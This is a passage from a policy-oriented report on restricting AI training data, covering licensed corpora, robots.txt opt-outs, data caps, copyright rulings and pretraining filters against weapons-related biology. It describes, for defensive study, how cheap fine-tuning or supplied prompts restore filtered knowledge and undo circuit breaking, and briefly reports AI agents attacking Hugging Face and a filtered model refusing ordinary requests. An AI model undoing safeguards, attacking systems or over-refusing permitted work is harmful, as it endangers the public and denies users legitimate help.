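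### Openly licensed text

A great deal of recent text is free to use. What US federal employees write as part of their jobs enters the public domain immediately, and many scientists, programmers and Wikipedia contributors publish under licences that let anyone copy, change and share their work for any purpose. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of such material from 30 sources and filtered it down to 1.8 terabytes. About half of the collection dates from 2020 or later. Its main set of pre-1929 books supplied only about 1% of the training mixture.

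They used it to train two versions of Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The table compares these with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text. The average covers 11 tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU, which consists of exam questions in many academic subjects.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
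|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 |
| Comma | 2 | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 |

The models compared with Comma at 1 and 2 trillion tokens date from 2023 and 2024, and data preparation had improved by the time Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma. Their smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison, because they trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile model averaged 40.8, and the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of web pages, averaged 43.7. The licence requirement therefore lowered performance modestly. Qwen3's much larger lead is harder to interpret, because it trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens and nobody has tried to match that with openly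 licensed text.

Comma does well on academic knowledge and programming but badly on HellaSwag. About a third of its training mixture was scientific papers, and another third was code, discussion among programmers and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking HellaSwag scores to training on personal blogs, tutorials and text about hobbies and sports, which the collection mostly lacks.

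A law requiring open licences for training data would be arbitrary as a safety measure. It would leave most of the technical knowledge that worries biosecurity experts available for training, since the largest set of papers in the collection includes about 2.4 million in medicine and 1.5 million in biology. It would also remove much of the informal writing in which ordinary people describe their lives, which Pope thought a model needs in order to imitate people well. No one has tested whether Comma is harder to align.

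Enforcing such a law would also take a lot of checking. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and they left out several large collections because of it. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of the internet for Creative Commons licences, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a page's licence may cover only one of its pictures.

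### Leaving out websites that object

A milder rule lets developers use anything on the open web unless the owner objects. Website owners usually object through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may collect which pages. Developers can ignore this file unless a law requires them to follow it.

The Swiss model Apertus is an example of full compliance at scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Most developers who respect robots.txt apply only the rules in force when a page was crawled. The Swiss team looked up each large site's rules in January 2025 and applied them to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the data in other languages. The training data was not all licensed, because the team kept pages from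 sites that had set no restrictions.

The smaller Apertus scored 61.6% on MMLU before fine-tuning, close to the 63.4% of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 65.2%, well below the 75.9% of the Llama model of the same size and the 83.3% of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. On a set of general language understanding tests, the larger Apertus averaged 67.5% and the larger Llama 67.3%.

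The opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of the MMLU gap. Both versions of Apertus left out the same websites, but only the larger one fell far behind Llama. Around 40% of the data was in languages other than English, with more than 1,800 languages in all, and Apertus led other fully open models on several multilingual tests. The team also had not yet applied the reinforcement learning that most rivals use after pretraining to improve mathematics and programming.

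Some of the same researchers isolated the effect of the opt-outs in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025). They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with data from websites that had opted out and one without it. Across ten general tests, the model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. The difference is too small to matter with or without the single test that accounts for it; excluding that test would put the unrestricted model ahead by about 0.3 points.

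They then removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6%. Republished text probably helped make up for the missing sources. In the original data, 0.354% of documents shared a long run of words with a *New York Times* article, and 0.267% still did after the *Times* and the other objecting sites were removed. About three-quarters of the overlap remained through copies on other sites. This supports the prediction of Huh and colleagues that varied data can make up for missing sources. It also shows that restricting sources is a poor way to remove particular information.

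Excluding objecting sites hurt performance more clearly in medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and continued training it with and without medical pages from objecting sites. Those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Models trained without objecting sites were also worse at handling facts from tables and at resisting false claims written to mislead them. The researchers could not test whether excluding these sites would hurt larger models more.

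Opt-outs have grown quickly since the middle of 2023, when the largest affected sites began to block OpenAI's crawler. By April 2024 they covered 5 to 7% of the tokens in several major web datasets. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The Swiss results reflect the web before that change. If most sites blocked AI crawlers, far less republished text would remain to fill the gaps.

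### A limit on the amount of text

A law could instead limit quantity, whatever the source. The best-known way to estimate the effect comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted this formula, often named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

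L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. A is 406.4 and B is 410.7. The second term shrinks as the model grows, but the third shrinks only as the data grows.

If a government capped training data at 1 trillion tokens, the data term would be about 0.18, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.18 = 1.87. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the same dimensions as the larger Apertus, would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.08, which comes to about 1.86 when the terms are not rounded first. On these figures, no amount of compute could make up for the cap.

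This conclusion depends on the exact fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, including Barnett, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula did not fit those data well. Their version has an E of 1.82, an A of 482 with an exponent of 0.348, and a B of 2,085 with an exponent of 0.366. In the range that matters for a cap, the data terms are less than half as large as in the published formula.

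| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 fit | Data term, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion (talkie) | 0.261 | 0.139 |
| 1 trillion (smaller Comma run) | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| 15 trillion (Apertus) | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 0.066 | 0.023 |

Under the corrected 2024 formula, a developer limited to 1 trillion tokens could match the 70-billion-parameter model by building one with about 1.5 trillion parameters. The 2022 fit had implied that no model, however large, could make up for that data limit. By the 6 × N × D rule of thumb, training the bigger model would take 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴, or about 40% more. It would also cost around 20 times as much to run, if it used all its parameters for every token. Both calculations extrapolate well beyond the evidence, since the original experiments used at most about 500 billion tokens.

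Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over a dataset work almost as well as new text, after which each pass adds less. Their formula for the effective amount of data, with U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, is approximately

U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

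Four passes over 1 trillion unique tokens are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 trillion unique tokens, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 trillion. No amount of repetition would be worth more than 16.4 trillion. The longer Comma run fits this pattern. Kandpal and colleagues repeated their whole mixture, so that some sources appeared up to 16 times, and the average score still rose by 2.7 points.

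A legislator would therefore have to decide whether to cap unique text or all tokens processed. Developers could get around a cap on unique text by repeating it or by adding examples that a model generates. A cap on all tokens processed would prevent both workarounds, but it would work much like a compute control.

Even without legal restrictions, the supply of human text may limit training data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the stock of public human text is worth about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If the largest datasets kept growing 2.5-fold a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion during 2027. The true stock could be several times smaller or larger than the estimate.

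Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. On the 2024 fit, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens reduces the data term by only 0.02, less than half the reduction from going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion. But scarcity changes the effect of a legal restriction. While new text is plentiful, a developer who loses one source can replace it with another, as the news experiment showed. Once developers are using everything available, each source that a law removes leaves them with less data, and they have more reason to pay for private archives or generate their own data.

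### Copyright in the courts

Courts have so far imposed nothing like the regime in Barnett's example. In the first important American ruling, in February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware rejected an AI company's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The company, Ross Intelligence, had trained a legal search tool on editorial summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, so the ruling is a weak guide to how courts will treat chatbots.

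Two California decisions in June 2025 were more favourable to developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying and scanning printed books, but that keeping a permanent library of millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement concerned how the company had obtained the books and required no changes to its models.

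In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing works. If higher courts adopt his reasoning over Alsup's, developers could need licenses to train on protected books in the United States.

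European courts disagreed over whether a trained model contains the works it was trained on. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the English High Court held that an image generator was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. A week later, in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a model able to reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them, and that the European exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) did not cover those copies.

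The Munich approach targets memorisation, which developers can reduce while still training on the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a method that excludes a small share of tokens from the training loss, so the model never learns to predict every word of a passage. The model did not reproduce test passages word for word even after seeing them 128 times. A developer could use this method to comply with a ban on memorised copies while the model still learned the facts and style of a copyrighted book, so the ban would do little to slow AI.

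All five rulings came from courts of first instance, and higher courts may disagree. But the English case already shows that a national rule is easy to avoid if it applies only to training within the country, because a developer can train abroad and sell the finished model at home.

### What copyright has cost developers

None of this appears to have slowed the leading developers measurably. Most of them keep their training data secret, so a small delay would be hard to detect, but the known losses are small relative to the industry's growth. If datasets grow 2.5-fold a year, losing 8% of the tokens sets a developer back by about 33 days. Anthropic's settlement was large for a copyright case, but it came to about 12% of the $13 billion the company raised from investors that month. Casper expected copyright law to slow risky research by reducing revenue. That could still happen, but it would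 take much larger payments or a ban.

A requirement to license training data would be harder on smaller developers. OpenAI's 2024 agreement to use News Corp's articles was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, a sum few universities or start-ups could pay. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying people even low wages for writing the pretraining data would cost billions of dollars. Costs this high would favour companies that already have large revenues, and publishers whose archives are big enough to be worth negotiating for separately.

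Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), an opinion piece against wider copyright, uses the start-up Ross as its example. Ross asked to license Westlaw's material from Thomson Reuters, which refused, and the lawsuit put Ross out of business. The case is unusual because the rights-holder was also the main competitor, but the same conflict would arise wherever a company both owns valuable data and builds AI. Small developers can avoid licence fees by using open collections like the Common Pile, though their models will be somewhat less capable. A strict licensing law would limit small developers to such collections while richer rivals paid for other data, so it could concentrate AI development in fewer companies without making any of them more careful.

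## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of language models

A content filter selects text by subject, so it can catch the same passage on every website that has copied it. Copyright rules depend on who owns the text, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. Filters that remove weapons-related biology before pretraining are the clearest example so far of a targeted restriction, although developers have adopted them voluntarily.

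Other safeguards come later in development. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or screen questions and answers with separate software. Both leave dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning methods try to erase it after pretraining, but a little further training usually brings it back. This recovery is most serious for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. If filtering works, there is nothing to bring back, because the model never learned the material.

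*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of filtering. It compared language models trained from scratch with and without a filter. Casper had disputed Barnett's argument three years earlier. A conference version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### A two-stage filter

The team began with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had identified as close to weapons-related biology but fairly harmless in themselves. A language model processed about 15,000 of them and extracted technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.

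The first stage was a simple word search. About 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the search terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that estimated how likely a document was to contain the target knowledge. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were research papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, since dangerous information on the web does not always look like a paper. The classifier rejected any document with an estimate above about 1%, so the team was willing to lose a lot of harmless text.

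Building and running both stages of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About 70% of that was one-time computation to create the filter, which another developer could avoid by reusing it, so the compute required is a poor reason not to filter.

The word search alone is a much cruder filter. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share is probably higher in real training data, where target documents are rarer. The word search flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, while a version of the full filter that removed only documents the classifier rated above 50% took out 0.94%. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents the word search flagged were harmless.

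### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens per model. They made up for the text that filtering removed to keep this amount equal. Training had a long stage on web text and a short final stage on selected material, and the team tried different filters in each.

To measure dangerous knowledge without including any in the test, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless topics close to weapons research. A model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare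 the options.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice (%) | Answers rated separately (%) | MMLU (%) | General average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word search | Word search | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word search | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Word search | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

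When the models rated answers separately, every filter brought the score to within two points of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filters removed only 35% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The models may have kept some relevant knowledge, or they may still have found clues in the options.

Filtering hardly changed general ability, measured as the average score on MMLU, HellaSwag, a test of physical common sense and a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Three of the four filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one, mostly because of the last-word test, so the gain is probably not meaningful. Using the word search throughout lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Some loss is unsurprising because part of MMLU is biology.

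All of these models were weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, and nobody tested whether any of the models could help with a real weapon. The experiment is good evidence that a filter can remove facts with little compute, but much weaker evidence about how far that would hinder an attacker.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, 2.9 points below the unfiltered model's 33.7%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because the margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores in general knowledge, code and prose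 did not fall significantly.

The unfiltered Anthropic model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the small absolute change doesn't mean the filter failed. Chen and colleagues didn't publish the model's size or how much text they removed, which makes a closer comparison with *Deep Ignorance* difficult.

### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker with an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the papers they had used to build the filter. The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which other researchers had added after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

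One of those earlier methods is circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal activity. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. An inspector with access to the weights could use this difference to check a developer's claims about filtering, since a model that only suppresses knowledge may recover it after harmless retraining.

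The 10,000-step attack used little compute in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. By the 6 × N × D rule, it needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a compute control aimed at large training runs would not detect it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, nearly 800,000 times as many as the attack.

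O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material might be harder. But they do not know how much of it an attacker would need, and a state or a well-funded group could afford far more. Results for language models may not carry over to other systems. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes filtering in protein models as effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

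The team also tried adding false information to the training data, hoping that a model that had learned falsehoods would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. They had a language model rewrite the papers on dangerous topics to include errors. Training on these papers slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the models' test scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

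### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses short passages of unwanted material, such as a sentence about disease in a news story about a drought or a paragraph of chemistry in a long novel. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

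Labelling tokens is difficult because their meaning depends on context. "Virus", for example, can be a medical or a computer security term. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 medical features in an existing model and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that the label covered whole phrases. They then trained a less compute-intensive classifier to reproduce these labels across the full dataset.

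They tried two ways of using the labels. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them, which is similar to the method the Apertus team used to prevent memorisation. In the second, a blank marker replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

In models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual tokens removed less knowledge of biology than filtering out whole documents, for the same reduction in medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable decline outside biology and medicine. They were roughly a tenth as likely as the unfiltered model to answer ordinary health questions correctly, and one called bone cysts a type of bacteria.

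### An exchange rate between data and compute

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. They measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, meaning that an unfiltered model could match it on medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

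This allows the two kinds of restriction to be compared. In these experiments, data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing 1.8 billion parameters by the square root of 7,000 gives about 22 million, so the token-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model of that size. The document-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A government could reduce medical ability to the same level by limiting compute, but this would reduce the model's ability in every other subject by as much.

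The figure of 7,000 does not measure how much extra compute would restore the lost skill. For a developer who has only filtered text, the factor would be higher still. On a logarithmic chart, loss fell more slowly for filtered models as compute grew. If both trends are straight lines, with slope *a* for unfiltered models and a smaller slope *b* for filtered ones, catching up with the unfiltered model takes

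7,000^(a/b)

times the original compute. If *b* were 80% of *a*, an invented value, the factor would be about 64,000. The filter would amount to a very severe compute limit that applied to one subject only.

Someone who has the missing text can restore the skill with much less compute. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered one. At the largest size, a model trained with medical tokens filtered out needed about 13 times as many retraining tokens as one treated with a leading unlearning method, while a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. As models grew, the compute needed for retraining fell as a share of pretraining compute. The filter therefore looked weaker, in relative terms, at larger sizes against an attacker who had the data, even though it looked stronger against a developer who lacked it.

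The exact ratio of 7,000 is somewhat uncertain because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained. That model had 61 million parameters, and by the same square rule the largest used about 870 times as much compute. The ratio is also based on how well models predict medical articles, which is not the same as practical skill. The finding that token filtering beat document filtering is more certain because it held at every model size they tried.

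### Information in the prompt

A model can also get the missing facts without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

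In 2025 the team thought this weakness was limited, because an attacker who could find the right documents could simply read them. O'Brien has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026), he writes that he can program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. A model might help an attacker in the same way, by doing work that the attacker understands but lacks the time or patience to do. O'Brien now worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic, and considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. He wants models that can neither learn the target knowledge nor reason about it when someone supplies it, and he thinks the science needed to build them is missing.

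The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for approved users, which would turn a restriction on content into a restriction on access. Rathi and Radford suggest a related arrangement, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that most of the filter's effect arises early in training, so a developer could add the missing material to a filtered model without retraining from scratch, though this also makes the restriction easy for the developer to undo.

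### Inferring what the filter removed

Filters look for text that states the target knowledge, but a model may be able to infer that knowledge from the text that remains. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several well-known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no single example contained the answer. Such inference was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

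Rathi and Radford describe an older case in which OpenAI filtered whole documents by language to train its 2019 model GPT-2 on English web pages. Occasional French quotations remained inside those pages and were enough to teach the model some basic French. The model that read medical tokens without learning to predict them has a similar weakness, since it could still form some idea of their meaning from the surrounding text. Replacing the tokens prevented this and gave the stronger results.

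A commenter on O'Brien's posts suggested that a capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from basic physics and chemistry, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove those subjects or weaken the model's reasoning. Huh and colleagues' convergence hypothesis gives this concern some support, but a model would still lack facts that do not follow from the remaining data, such as the result of an unpublished laboratory test.

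The published experiments don't show how well filtering works on models that can reason at length, because they used models with 1.8 or 6.9 billion parameters, which are poor at long chains of reasoning. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed, or from a handful in its prompt. They think a filter would still help, because the model would have to write out much more of its reasoning, giving monitoring software more to detect. This helps only while someone is monitoring the model, which nobody can guarantee for a downloaded copy.

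### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. It has been less successful with toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with harmful text removed, and found that these models did not consistently resist attack better than unfiltered ones. They reason that insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. Evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning certain facts does not show that it can also improve the model's values.

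Barnett, and separately Hausenloy and colleagues, worried that restricting data could make a model harder to align. For factual knowledge, Rathi and Radford found little sign of this. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The unfamiliar words in medical questions seem to have been enough for it to tell them apart.

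There were two exceptions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also bad at telling one removed subject from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to decline everything in a dangerous field, but would struggle to make it help with vaccine research while refusing weapons research.

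Skills lie between facts and dispositions. Finding a security flaw in a program uses much the same knowledge as writing or repairing the program, so there may be no separate body of text to remove. In its work on GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities with both harmful and beneficial uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its Claude models.

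Removing such skills can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An open model trained without cybersecurity data would not have refused the work, but it might have lacked the knowledge to help.

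### Mistakes in the labels

Every filter depends on someone's definition of dangerous text, and a classifier applies that definition imperfectly. The model may learn from dangerous documents that the classifier misses, and it loses useful knowledge when the classifier removes harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which did little harm to their models because the target was narrow and plenty of other text was available.

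Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labeling errors by reversing some of their labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove far more text, but the models then did worse at everything and needed more compute to recover the abilities they were meant to keep.

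A classifier that does well in tests may also fail in use. Chen and colleagues compared six methods on artificial documents written by language models. A large Claude model with written instructions about what to flag did best. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. Filters that do nothing could therefore satisfy a law that required a certain accuracy on a standard test. Testing the finished model would be more informative, but most of the training cost would already have been paid.

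Even an accurate classifier removes text based on its subject rather than on what a model learns from it. It may therefore keep harmless-looking passages that contribute a great deal to a dangerous skill and remove alarming ones that contribute nothing. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing text by its measured influence on the trained model, but they have not tried this.

### What developers report

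O'Brien and colleagues found statements in 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that they filter pretraining data for dangerous content, but none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. In a typical statement, OpenAI wrote that it had used an existing filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies hide the details of pretraining to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. Legal pressure over the source of data may therefore make it harder to verify limits on its content.

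In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results and that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot admits the model can still identify security flaws but claims that other advanced models are better at it.

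The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeds 81% of the time, so it keeps most of the skill, and an attacker who can try several times may hardly notice the difference. The filter may have had a limited effect partly because it was applied late. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from mid-training, a stage of selected data after the main pretraining, and from reinforcement learning. If the main pretraining data still contained the material, the model could have learned from it before then. The result is also consistent with the view that hacking is hard to separate from programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

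O'Brien used this case to explain his worry that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He thought the results looked weak and that headlines about reduced hacking ability did not convey this. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, after which anyone could fine-tune the model on the removed material. The company's test compared two versions of the model before any such fine-tuning, so it did not measure how much an attacker could restore.

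### When other models are unfiltered

An attacker who can choose between models will avoid the filtered one. Filtering a model therefore reduces the danger only if the model would otherwise have been more useful to an attacker than the best unfiltered alternative, and only by that difference. For a small model that is weaker than the leading ones, the reduction is close to zero. For the strongest open-weight model, it could be large, but it lasts only until someone releases an unfiltered model of similar strength.

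Some developers already reason this way. Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an August 2025 test in which the company fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse, gave it web browsing for the biology tasks, and compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

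Comparing a new model with existing ones is a sensible test for a single release, but it gives little protection if every developer relies on it, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the baseline includes closed models, the capabilities of open models can keep rising after them indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual lag between closed and open models at six to twelve months.

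A legal requirement to filter training data would solve part of this problem by binding every developer in its jurisdiction. It would still fail if one capable developer elsewhere published an unfiltered model, because copies would easily cross borders. Compute controls have an advantage because a government that controls the supply of chips can influence developers outside its territory. It could make access to chips conditional on filtering, though inspectors would then need to see the training data or test the finished model.

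Unfiltered models that are already public cannot be withdrawn, and they may still matter after newer, filtered models overtake them. The tests with supplied summaries suggest that the knowledge and the reasoning needed for dangerous help can come from different sources. An attacker could ask an old unfiltered model for the missing facts and give them to a newer filtered model that reasons better. The protection from filtering would then depend on how much dangerous knowledge the old models contain and how reliably they reproduce it, both of which were fixed at release.

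## Withholding virus data from biological AI models

Some AI models learn biology from genetic sequences instead of text. A few of their developers have trained them without data on viruses so that publishing the models would not help anyone design a dangerous virus. Most of these models take far less compute to train than the leading language models, so limits on chips would barely affect them. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want governments to control the data instead.

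### What a biological sequence model learns

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. They write DNA the same way, using a four-letter alphabet. A biological sequence model is a neural network that learns to predict letters in these strings, much as a language model learns to predict words. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a protein model with up to 98 billion parameters. During training, the company hid parts of each protein, and the model learned to fill them in. The training data also included the shapes and functions of proteins. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

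Predicting letters teaches a model something about how molecules work, because evolution tends to eliminate sequences that work badly. To test this, researchers alter a protein in many ways in the laboratory and measure how well each version functions. They rank the versions by these measurements and again by the probability the model assigns to each sequence, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

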